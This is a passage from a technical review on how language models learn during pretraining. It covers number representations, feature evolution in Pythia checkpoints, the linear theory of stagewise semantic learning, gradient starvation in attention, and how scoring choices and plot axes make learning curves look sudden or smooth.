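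Fu and colleagues trained several models of up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. An LSTM, an older type of network without attention, had more Fourier power at period 10 than a transformer, but probes trained on the LSTM performed at chance. Probes trained on the transformer reached a κ (accuracy corrected for chance) of 96% for odd versus even (period 2) and 85% for the last digit (period 10). The frequencies of numbers in the training text also have peaks at these periods, so Fourier power alone is poor evidence that a model has learned anything about numbers beyond how common they are.

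During the transformer's training, power and probe accuracy both rose smoothly from the start, with no phase transition. The curves combine results for a thousand numbers, so they could hide jumps in the vectors for individual numbers. But experiments with altered training conditions showed that the model can learn part of the code from very limited evidence, which may explain the smooth rise.

| What the researchers changed | κ for the last digit |
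|---|---|
| Replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts | 28.8% |
| Limited the context to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Let the model see only one number at a time | 45.0% |
| Limited the context to 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Limited the context to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Let the model see up to eight numbers at a time | 77.2% |
| Nothing | 85.4% |

A neighbouring word, a longer passage and other nearby numbers each help somewhat, even without the others. Steady growth requires partial information to be useful in this way. However, these figures come from the end of training, so they don't directly show the order in which the model learned to use each kind of evidence.

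#### Learning to add

Fu and colleagues got very different results when they trained transformers from scratch only on addition. In one version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token. There were only about 500,000 such addition problems, and the model saw each around 1,000 times. With the AdamW optimiser and one of two random seeds, the model first learned the training examples, and then its accuracy on new problems jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. With the other seed, it never generalised.

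Probes for the last digit and other remainders stayed near chance in the single-token models, so the run that generalised must have found a different solution. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the same number code forms gradually from text and suddenly from arithmetic. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often the jump occurs.

Models don't always learn arithmetic suddenly either. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the model had to handle them in blocks of three digits, and each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000 (the remainder after dividing by 1,000). The models learned this smoothly with both optimisers, and by the end the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. The difference is probably because the model with a small, repeated dataset could do well in training without generalising, while there were far too many nine-digit sums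 to memorise. Ordinary text is more like the nine-digit case, because the model keeps seeing new examples.

### Following individual features

Whole circuits and thousand-number averages are coarse, so researchers have also tried to follow much smaller units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as the sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Researchers can train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards, or train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints. In a crosscoder, a feature keeps its identity across checkpoints while its direction and strength change.

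Matching features between separately trained autoencoders is risky, because a feature that seems to vanish between checkpoints may still be in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds and found that they shared only 30% of their features.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Apart from features present from the start, most began to form around step 1,000. Some of these reached full strength abruptly and others gradually. Most features also changed direction sharply around that step, so that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular, and then rotated slowly until the end of training.

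Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those involved in induction mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, much later than induction heads appear in Pythia. Perhaps the heads begin to work early and the model spends much of training adding specific features that use them.

Ge and colleagues found a similar sequence in number agreement. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" appeared later. Three features in turn made the largest contribution, much as attention heads replaced one another in the work of Tigges and colleagues.

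#### What a feature responds to and what it does

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, distinguished the tokens that activate a feature from the direction it adds to the model's internal vector. They trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and picked out about 50 long-lived features in each model. The tokens that activated these features were largely settled by step 1,000, but the features' directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones and took much of training to develop.

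Some of the evidence for this combination of sudden and gradual learning is weak. Stecher and colleagues report that features appeared, vanished and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. But their first two checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, the next two 9,000, and later ones 23,000 to 40,000. If each comparison between checkpoints produced the same number of false matches and mismatches, the wider spacing alone would make the apparent rate per step 9 times lower in the second interval than in the first, and 23 to 40 times lower in later ones.

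They also put the step-1,000 directions of the long-lived features into the finished 160-million-parameter model, which raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features. But the model's whole internal space had rotated since step 1,000, so old directions could raise the loss even if the features themselves hadn't improved. The result is also limited evidence about meaning, because removing the 19 features that were hardest to interpret, many of which respond to fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32 raised it by almost nothing.

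#### Change after the ability has levelled off

Better evidence that features sharpen slowly comes from *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025), a study of agreement in Pythia-1B and two other models of similar size. Pythia's accuracy levelled off by 4 billion tokens, in line with Yao and colleagues' results, but the features behind it kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, they included detectors for particular pieces of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans". At 4 billion, there was a detector for plural nouns that refer to people, and by 286 billion there were detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance".

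To measure when a feature mattered, the researchers estimated how much ablating it would hurt agreement at each of three checkpoints, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total. The preposition detector had shares of 0%, 1% and 99%, so nearly all its importance arose after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, the features for different languages overlapped more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, though the model performed similarly at both points. The model apparently merged some language-specific features into shared ones.

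These crosscoders compared at most three checkpoints, so they can't show whether the preposition detector grew steadily or suddenly between 4 and 286 billion tokens. Widely spaced checkpoints are a common problem in this research. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that the neurons for particular concepts were concentrated in the first layer at step 1,000 but distributed very differently at step 100,000, which is compatible with almost any speed of change. Descriptions of speed also vary. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes a group of grammar-related neurons as emerging "very rapidly" within 25,000 steps, but that would be about a sixth of a Pythia run.

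### When slow growth is likely

The slow cases suggest that a mechanism grows steadily when training rewards partial progress, either because the parts already exist or because each part helps by itself. Existing parts don't guarantee slow growth, however, because the speed depends on the size of the reward. The induction circuit also builds on a part that already works, the previous-token head, but in Dong's results the rest of the circuit formed quickly. Completing that circuit greatly improves the model's predictions, whereas Quirke and colleagues detected no improvement from connecting the German neuron to the trigrams.

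The readout is harder to explain this way. He and colleagues tracked its weights with a crosscoder fitted directly to them, and found that the readout reorganised between about steps 512 and 1,600 in Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In the same window, probes began to recover word categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. One might expect these categories to develop over much of the run instead, because each word has its own row of weights in the readout, and a model can benefit from moving one word closer to others of its kind without sorting the whole vocabulary.

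This semantic structure forms between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. It may have grown steadily over those steps, helped by a learning rate close to its peak. But a steady climb over 1,000 steps is a phase transition on the scale of a 143,000-step run. Rewarding partial progress can therefore remove the plateau before learning starts without making the learning slow.

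## Two theories of why meaning is learned in stages

The readouts of three Pythia models came to encode many categories within about 1,000 steps, although a model could sort words into categories one word at a time. A possible explanation comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, in which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) argued that networks learn patterns shared by many items, starting with the broadest. If they are right, a category such as "animal" can form quickly because every animal word strengthens the same pattern.

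Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, argue instead that common surface patterns, such as punctuation, delay the learning of deeper relationships, which the model then picks up suddenly. Both theories predict sudden steps, but they differ on what causes the delay before each one.

### From broad distinctions to fine ones

Saxe and colleagues wanted to explain how people acquire concepts. Children usually distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish, and their ideas can change abruptly after long stable periods. The theory models this with a small network that receives an item and must produce its properties. The items in the researchers' example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the table below shows a slightly larger version.

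| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits any such table into patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast between items with the properties that vary along with it. It also has a strength, called a singular value, which is larger the more of the table the pattern accounts for. This table splits into four patterns:

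| Pattern | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

The broad patterns are stronger because they involve more items and more shared properties. If the table had six properties common to all four items, three specific to each kingdom and two specific to each species, the strengths would be in the ratio 4:2:1. Saxe and colleagues found the same order in larger artificial datasets, in which properties were passed down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutated.

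If the network learns the strongest patterns first, it makes some odd mistakes along the way. Its scores for "flies" would go through these stages:

| Patterns learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Also canary against salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a while, the network gives "the salmon can fly" as high a score as "the canary can fly", although no fish in its training data flies. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. The error on one fact can therefore grow while the total error falls, so a researcher who tested only that fact would see neither a phase transition nor gradual refinement.

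### The learning curve of one pattern

The network in the theory multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another, with nothing nonlinear in between. A pattern's strength in the network is therefore a product of weights from the two layers. If both weights equal w, the strength is a = w², and gradient descent changes it at the rate

da/dt = (2/τ) × a × (s − a).

When a is near zero, growth is slow for the same reason as in the simplified calculation for induction heads: each weight's growth depends on the other weight, which is still tiny. Solving the equation gives the learning curve:

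a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a(t) is the pattern's strength in the network at time t;
- s is its strength in the data, which a(t) approaches;
- a₀ is its strength in the network at the start, which is small because the initial weights are small;
- t is the number of passes through the training data;
- τ sets the time scale, and is smaller when the learning rate is higher or there are more examples per pass.

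The curve reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1), and it takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90%. With a₀ = 0.001, this gives:

| Strength in the data | Time to half height | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04τ | 0.55τ |
| 2 | 1.90τ | 1.10τ |
| 1 | 3.45τ | 2.20τ |

When the pattern of strength 4 is 90% complete, the pattern of strength 1 is about 1% complete. The network would appear to have learned a broad distinction and nothing of a finer one, though it has been learning both from the start.

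Smaller starting weights make the steps look more sudden. If a₀ is a millionth instead of a thousandth, the pattern of strength 1 takes 6.91τ to reach half height, but its rise still takes 2.20τ. Reducing a₀ further can make the wait arbitrarily long relative to the rise, so whether the rise counts as a phase transition depends partly on how researchers initialise the network.

The stages also depend on having two layers. With a single layer, a pattern's learned strength a grows at the rate (s − a)/τ, which is fastest at the start. Every pattern then reaches half its final strength s after about 0.69τ, however large s is.

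### Many steps, one smooth curve

Real text contains far more than four patterns. If their strengths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the kth pattern takes about k times as long to learn as the first, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Learning it reduces the squared error by 1/k². The remaining error is about 0.095 after ten patterns and 0.010 after 100, so it falls roughly in inverse proportion to time.

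The steps also overlap. With a₀ = 0.001, the patterns of strength 1/2 and 1/3 reach half height 2.5τ apart, but their rises take 4.4τ and 6.6τ. Each pattern follows its own S-shaped curve, but the overlap makes the total smooth. The model as a whole can therefore learn gradually even when it learns individual patterns suddenly.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found something similar in real language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation text. For each token, they fitted an S-shaped curve and took its midpoint as the time the model learned that token. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. The sum of the fitted curves closely matched the model's smooth overall loss.

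The midpoints seem to reflect real properties of the text. The example tokens that Wang and colleagues show had similar learning times in three runs with different seeds. In a 290-million-parameter model, they also gave more weight to training samples with many tokens that an earlier model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Between those steps, validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

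The good fit doesn't by itself show that the model learned each token suddenly, because a wide S-shaped curve can also fit a slow improvement. The curves also don't match Saxe and colleagues' theory. In the worked example, the pattern of strength 1 arrives 3.3 times later than the pattern of strength 4 and takes four times as long to rise. But when Wang and colleagues aligned the tokens by learning time, early and late tokens had highly similar curves. If late tokens really are learned as quickly as early ones, the linear theory explains the order of learning better than its speed.

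### Exact results for word embeddings

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to ordinary text, at least for simple models. It studies word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, or embedding, and makes the vectors of words that often occur together more alike. The researchers replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation and gave every pair of words equal weight, which let them calculate what the model learns, and when, from word counts alone.

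In this simplified version, the product of the vectors for words i and j should approach

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ × (P_ij + P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is how often the two words occur near each other and P_i P_j is how often they would do so by chance. If a pair occurs together three times as often as chance predicts, M_ij is 1. It is 0 for a pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, and −2 for a pair that never does.

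The patterns are now the eigenvectors of M, and their strengths are its eigenvalues. If the starting weights are small enough, the model learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, each along an S-shaped curve. Karkada and colleagues proved this for starting vectors already aligned with the patterns. For random starting vectors, they give a derivation that they expect can be made fully rigorous.

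The predictions held up well in training on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. The three strongest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. The simplified model also solved 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". Word2vec itself solved 68.0%, so the approximations seem to keep most of what matters.

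A pattern in this sense often doesn't match a concept people would recognise. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between forms such as "went" and "going" was mostly spread over a handful of patterns, some related to history or change over time. The model therefore learns the distinction in several steps, and weaker patterns learned later can add noise to it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, likewise found that single patterns were hard to interpret, but that combinations of five to seven picked out groups such as past-tense verbs and proper names. A concept could therefore develop gradually even if each of its patterns formed in a single step.

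The same word counts can explain the shapes that groups of words form. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces curved arrangements of words to regularities in how often the words occur together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) shows that the twelve months form circles because how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Saxe and colleagues showed that for items arranged in a ring, the broadest waves around the ring are the strongest patterns. A model should then learn roughly what time of year a month falls in before it learns to separate neighbouring months.

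#### Predicting the next word

Zhao and Thrampoulidis brought the theory closer to language models. They used sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]" and built a table of which words can follow each context, ignoring how often they do. In their analysis, the time a model takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. A two-layer transformer learned in the expected order. It separated animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and learned finer groups, such as animals that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

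The proof covers less than the experiment. It uses squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy loss (−log P), which makes the patterns interact. It also assumes each context has its own freely adjustable vector, so it doesn't cover how a transformer computes that vector from the words.

### What the linear theory leaves out

Saxe and colleagues assume small starting weights, a low learning rate, squared error and uncorrelated inputs. Words in text are strongly correlated, and the optimisers used for language models enlarge small updates, which should shorten the early plateau. Language models also have many more words than dimensions. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) points out that this makes even a model without attention hard to analyse when its input and output vectors are trained together. Transformers contain such vectors too, so they are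 hard to analyse for the same reason.

A more basic limit is that the theory uses linear networks, and Saxe and colleagues list binding items to roles in events among the abilities that need nonlinear processing. A linear network can only add up the effects of separate words. It could learn that "with the" favours tools and that "delivered" favours vehicles, but it couldn't make the effect of "with the" depend on the verb. The theory therefore covers knowledge such as "a truck is a vehicle" much better than knowledge of the truck's semantic role in a sentence.

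In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) extend the idea of stages to words in context. They found that when the starting weights are small, a token's vector first reflects which answers the token tends to go with, and only later its combinations with other tokens. In an addition task, the vectors for numbers first formed a line in order of size and later separated into odd and even.

Their explanation again involves multiplying small numbers. The effect of a combination of tokens on one token's vector depends on the vectors of the others. If those vectors start at a size of about 0.01, each extra token makes the effect roughly 100 times weaker. This weakening disappears as the vectors grow. Yao, Hang and Xu extended the analysis to attention and compared it with a real language model's training run. Chang and co-authors observed a similar order, with models progressing from single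 words to longer sequences.

For semantic roles, this suggests that a model should learn to expect tools after "with the" before it learns which tools suit which verbs. It doesn't predict how many training steps would separate the two. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that in Pythia, the match between word vectors and linguistic features peaked about 15% of the way through training (around step 21,000), while the vectors themselves kept changing. That fits a theory in which the model keeps learning weaker patterns, but it also fits many others.

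### How surface patterns could hold back deeper ones

Zhao and Du's theory concerns competition within an attention head. Consider a small program:

LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1

To work out what it returns, a model must connect the last "v1" to the line that defines it. Tokens such as "LET", "=" and ";" appear in nearly every program, but they don't help to choose between variables. Zhao and Du call these common local patterns syntax and the link between a variable and its definition semantics. Their argument runs as follows:

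1. Common patterns produce the largest gradients early in training, so the head learns to attend to tokens such as "=".
2. The softmax makes the head's attention weights add up to 1. If "=" scores much higher than the right token, the right token's weight A_sem is about e^(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores.
3. The gradient on the right token's score is

   ∂L/∂s_sem = A_sem × (∂L/∂A_sem − Σ A_k × ∂L/∂A_k).

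The bracketed term compares the effect of attending to the right token with the effect of what the head attends to now. Because A_sem multiplies the whole expression, the head gets almost no push towards the right token, however useful that token would be.

If only two tokens compete, the size of the push is proportional to A_sem × (1 − A_sem). This product is 0.25 when the tokens' scores are equal, 0.0066 when they differ by 5, and 0.000045 when they differ by 10.

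A simplified calculation shows why the release could be sudden. Suppose that attending to the right token is always equally useful, so that the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to this push. If the gap starts at 10, the head spends 99.3% of the time reducing it to 5 and 0.7% closing the rest. Zhao and Du also suggest that the head's confidence in surface tokens may weaken for other reasons, such as conflicting patterns in the data or regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights).

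The softmax argument is sound within its scope, but the explanation of why surface patterns dominate is less convincing. Zhao and Du assume that the loss curves more steeply in the directions that matter for syntax, which makes the gradients there larger. But they use a quadratic approximation of the loss, in which gradient descent moves along each such direction independently, so a large gradient in one direction does not reduce the gradient in another. Steep curvature could explain why a model learns syntax first, but any suppression of the other gradients would have to come from the softmax.

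They tested the assumption about curvature on the finished Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model. A shift of 0.2 raised the loss by about 1.4 in syntactic directions and by less than 0.2 in semantic ones. This doesn't show how sharply the loss curved early in training, when the suppression is supposed to happen.

#### The alignment ratio

To track the release, Zhao and Du define an alignment ratio,

ρ = ⟨G, M⟩² / (‖G‖² × ‖M‖²).

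G is the gradient of the matrix that determines where the head attends, and M is an ideal matrix that links each use of a variable to its source. The ratio ρ is the share of the squared gradient that points towards M. If the gradient has 3 units in that direction and 4 in unrelated ones, ρ is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36.

The theory divides training into three phases. During syntactic dominance, ρ is below a lower threshold and surface patterns account for most of the gradient. In the crossover, ρ rises and fluctuates. In systematic emergence, ρ passes an upper threshold and the head settles on the right link.

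Zhao and Du don't give values for the thresholds, so one could fit these phases after the fact to almost any curve that starts low and ends high. The definition also varies between the main text, which applies the ratio to gradients, and an appendix, which applies a version without the square to the weights. The two measures can behave very differently, because once a model has learned a link, its weights should stay aligned with M while the gradient towards M fades.

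### Tests on code and on Pythia

The researchers first trained small transformers on artificial programs with a vocabulary of 128 tokens. All the reported runs used the same seed, so they don't show how much the timing varies.

In one experiment, a four-layer model learned to return the value of a variable. The gradients on the variables' vectors stayed small while the loss was still high, and then surged. This pattern looks like a release, but it doesn't fully match the theory, which predicts much larger syntactic gradients early on. Zhao and Du report that the gradients on variables were about the same size as those on syntactic tokens.

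Another experiment tracked attention directly in a three-layer model trained on copying values until step 1,500 and then on addition. In both tasks, attention to the variables overtook attention to syntactic tokens as accuracy rose. The theory predicts this order, but any model that solves the task must eventually attend to the variables, whatever delayed it.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers changed the competition. Learning sped up when they blocked gradients to the vectors of syntactic tokens, and when they removed common syntactic markers from the programs. Adding noise to the gradients on variables slowed learning, but almost any theory would predict that. Removing the markers is a better test, though it also leaves the model with fewer irrelevant tokens to search through.

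The Pythia results show a much less sudden change than the theory suggests. Zhao and Du measured the alignment ratio at seven checkpoints in the 160-million-parameter model. It was near zero at first, spiked at step 5,000, collapsed, and then rose steadily from step 20,000. The steady rise covered the last 86% of the run, which is gradual refinement. The only evidence for the spike is a single measurement.

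Zhao and Du compared Pythia-1.4B at steps 1,000, 20,000 and 143,000. They chose the attention head that best linked names in the finished model and examined it at the earlier steps. On English chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", the head already attended to the preceding name at step 1,000 and continued to throughout. On chains of variables in code, the same behaviour developed later and less fully. Zhao and Du attribute this to stronger syntactic patterns in code and to Pythia's limited exposure to code. Limited exposure would be enough to explain the difference without any suppression.

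In another test, two fully trained models filled in a missing variable. Disabling the eight heads that attended most strongly to definitions reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on Python from 0.335 to 0.265, while disabling eight random heads reduced it to 0.295. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 0.890 to 0.853 without the definition heads and to 0.882 without the random ones. The definition heads matter more than random heads, especially in Qwen, but the result doesn't show how they formed.

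Finally, the researchers fine-tuned both models with an extra objective that rewarded attention to the right definition. On Python, this raised Llama's score by 0.027, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 0.008. A simpler method that only sharpened attention, without specifying where it should go, raised the score by 0.016. In all four combinations of model and programming language, it achieved 59–83% of the full method's gain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from sharper attention in general.

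### From variables to semantic roles

Variable binding is a narrow kind of semantics because the answer is already in the text and the model has to find it, as with Anna's and Ben's rooms. But "truck" doesn't appear in "The courier delivered the package with the", so to predict it the model has to combine the verb and the preposition with what it has learned about deliveries.

Surface patterns also have a different effect in English than in the programs, where attention to "=" distracts from the right variable. In a semantic-role prompt, "with" is both a common surface word and the best clue to the role. A head that attends to it early already has much of the information needed to identify the role, so gradient starvation gives little reason to expect a delay in learning the basic difference between Instrument and Goal.

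The theory could still apply to finer distinctions. A knife is a likely instrument after "cut the bread with the", and a truck after "delivered the package with the". If a head attends almost entirely to "with", it may get too little signal to start using the verb. The model would then predict the same instruments after every verb for a long time before suddenly starting to use the verb. However, the softmax creates competition only within a single head, so other heads could attend to the verb from the start.

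Zhao and Du have some evidence from English. In a small task that involved linking entities, removing common function words also sped up learning. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.874 with their fine-tuning objective and 0.845 with ordinary fine-tuning. But working out what "it" refers to again means finding something earlier in the text, so this result supports extending the theory to reference more than to semantic roles.

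### How to tell the theories apart

The theories disagree about whether a common pattern affects the learning of a rarer one. In Saxe and colleagues' equations, each pattern's learning curve depends only on its own strength and starting point. Without the pattern of strength 4, the pattern of strength 1 would still reach half height after 3.45τ. If gradient starvation is right, weakening the common pattern should make the model learn the rarer one sooner.

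The two theories also predict different behaviour during the wait:

| Observation | Linear theory | Gradient starvation |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the date | The pattern's own strength in the data | How far a competing token leads in the attention scores |
| Growth halfway through the wait | About 31-fold, for strength 1 and a₀ = 0.001 | About twofold, from a gap of 10 |
| Early growth on a logarithmic plot | A straight line | Nearly flat, then a sharp upward bend |
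| Effect of weakening the common pattern | None | Earlier learning |

The figure for gradient starvation comes from the two-token calculation and refers to attention to the right token, while the figure for the linear theory refers to the strength of the pattern. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to track both attention and the model's preference for the right answer, and plot them on a logarithmic scale. In both cases, an ordinary accuracy curve would stay near zero and then jump.

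Zhao and Du's experiment favours the starvation theory, because learning came earlier without syntactic markers. A better version would replace each marker with one of many different filler tokens, so that the programs stayed the same length but no single token was common enough to dominate. It would also need several random seeds.

Gradient starvation can't be the only cause of sudden learning. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on random bits, which have no common surface patterns to compete with the right answer, and the models still learned in jumps.

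Each theory could also be right about a different part of a transformer. The linear theory fits word vectors and the readout best, because these store what many words have in common. Gradient starvation concerns attention, which has to find the right word in a particular sentence. Semantic roles depend on both parts, since the model must represent a truck as a vehicle and detect that the sentence requires a vehicle.

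A test on semantic roles would therefore need to separate the preposition's effect from the verb's. Researchers could measure how much more "with the" favours tools over places than "to the" does, and how much more "cut" favours "knife" over "truck" than "delivered" does. The preposition's effect could come first under either theory. If the verb's effect then grew exponentially from a tiny value, that would support the linear account. Starvation would be more likely if the verb's effect stayed flat while attention heads attended to the preposition, then jumped as their attention moved to the verb. Pythia's checkpoints after step 512 are too far apart to distinguish these curves, so the test would need a new training run with checkpoints every few dozen steps.

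## How the choice of test makes learning look sudden or smooth

Saving checkpoints every few dozen steps would show a learning curve in more detail, but its shape would still depend on what researchers plot. The same change in a model can look sudden on one measure and smooth on another. Averaging and the choice of time axis can affect the curve's shape just as much.

### How a score bends a curve

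Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is p^10.

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting ten in a row right | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.11 |

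If p increases evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, half of the gain in complete answers comes in the last 15% of that increase. A researcher who scored only complete answers would see a long flat stretch and then a sharp rise, even though p increased at a constant rate.

Even the probability of a single token rises slowly and then quickly when its loss falls at a steady rate, because the probability equals e^(−loss). If the loss falls evenly from 10 to 0, the probability stays below 1% for more than half of the fall, and half of its rise comes in the last 7%.

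Scores that depend only on which answer the model prefers also distort the learning curve. The margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. On one prompt, a steadily rising margin produces a jump from wrong to right as it passes zero. Over many prompts, the shape of the curve depends on how much the margins vary. For example, if the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and their mean rises steadily from −3 to 3, accuracy goes from 2% to 98% during the middle third of the rise. With a standard deviation of 3, accuracy goes only from 16% to 84% over the whole rise.

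Yao and colleagues' number-agreement test requires a model to choose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, so a bias towards one verb can hide early learning. Suppose a model favours "is" by 2 units whatever the subject, and the subject's number shifts this preference by s in the right direction. The model gets both sentences right only when s exceeds 2. If s grows evenly from 0 to 4, accuracy on pairs stays at zero for the first half of that time and then jumps to 100%, but the difference between the model's preferences in the two sentences, 2s, grows from the start. The Pythia models had such a bias at first, so some sensitivity to number could have been developing while their scores were near zero.

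Yao and colleagues also measured the average margin. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, Pythia-1B's margin rose from 3.21 to 3.48 while its accuracy fell by about four points, so the model became slightly more confident on average but made more mistakes.

### The 2023 argument about emergent abilities

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this kind of reasoning to challenge reports of "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. According to Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that many of the step-like curves came from all-or-nothing scores, and they found mostly smooth improvement when they replotted results with continuous measures. They accepted that some abilities might really appear abruptly and encouraged researchers to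 look inside the models.

The argument concerned differences between models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to checkpoints of one model. It explains how a score can create a jump, but does not show that any particular jump is an artefact. In response, later studies have mainly looked for jumps in continuous measures. Baherwani and colleagues, for example, found jumps in the probability of the right token as well as in the model's top choice. But log-probability would be a better test, because probability is a nonlinear function of it and can also make a smooth change look sudden.

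Hong and Hong replied with a character-level model of 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They tracked word length, vocabulary and the numbers of correct and incorrect words, and reported a transition that did not show in the loss. Their measures answer the original objection less fully than Hong and Hong suggest, because a character-level model produces a correct word only when all the word's letters fit together. A count of correct words therefore has much the same problem as a count of correct ten-token answers.

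There is no neutral scale for measuring the true shape of a learning curve. The log-probability of the right answer can improve greatly while that answer is still far too unlikely for the model to produce. The jump in fully correct answers is real and important for judging when a model becomes useful for a task, but it is only weak evidence about how the mechanism behind those answers formed.

### Averages, time axes and missing checkpoints

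Averaging usually has the opposite effect, making sudden changes look smooth. Suppose a model learns 100 items, each in a single step, at times that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from step 1,000 to step 100,000. The average score at step t is then

50 × log₁₀(t/1,000)%.

The curve rises by 50 points for each tenfold increase in steps, reaching 50% at step 10,000 and 100% at step 100,000. You can't tell from this smooth curve that every item was learned instantly. Many learning stages can add up to a smooth loss curve in the same way.

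Averaging runs with different seeds can also make sudden learning look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100%, the first at step 5,000 and one more every thousand steps until step 14,000, their average rises ten points at a time. This could happen in practice, since the timing of some abilities varies widely between runs. The spread between runs helps distinguish staggered jumps from gradual learning. When half the runs have jumped, their scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, while runs that climbed gradually together would have nearly identical scores throughout. Aligning the runs at the midpoint of each rise before averaging would preserve the jump.

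A logarithmic time axis can make steady learning look sudden. Suppose an ability grows at a constant rate over all 143,000 steps of a Pythia run. On an axis that starts at step 1, the first 10% of the growth takes up four-fifths of the width, and the other 90% falls in the last fifth. The curve would look nearly flat for most of the plot and then rise steeply.

A logarithmic axis also makes processes without an initial plateau look as if they have one. For example, a score that follows 1 − e^(−t/1,000), where t is the training step, rises fastest at the very beginning, reaching 10% at step 105 and 90% at about step 2,300. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve is S-shaped and looks nearly flat from step 1 to step 100.

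Hong and Hong argue that a transition is more convincing when it appears on a linear axis. A linear axis removes the false plateau but squeezes early changes together. In a run of 143,000 steps, the curve just described would complete 90% of its rise in the first 1.6% of the plot's width. Plotting the curve on both kinds of axis is better than relying on either alone.

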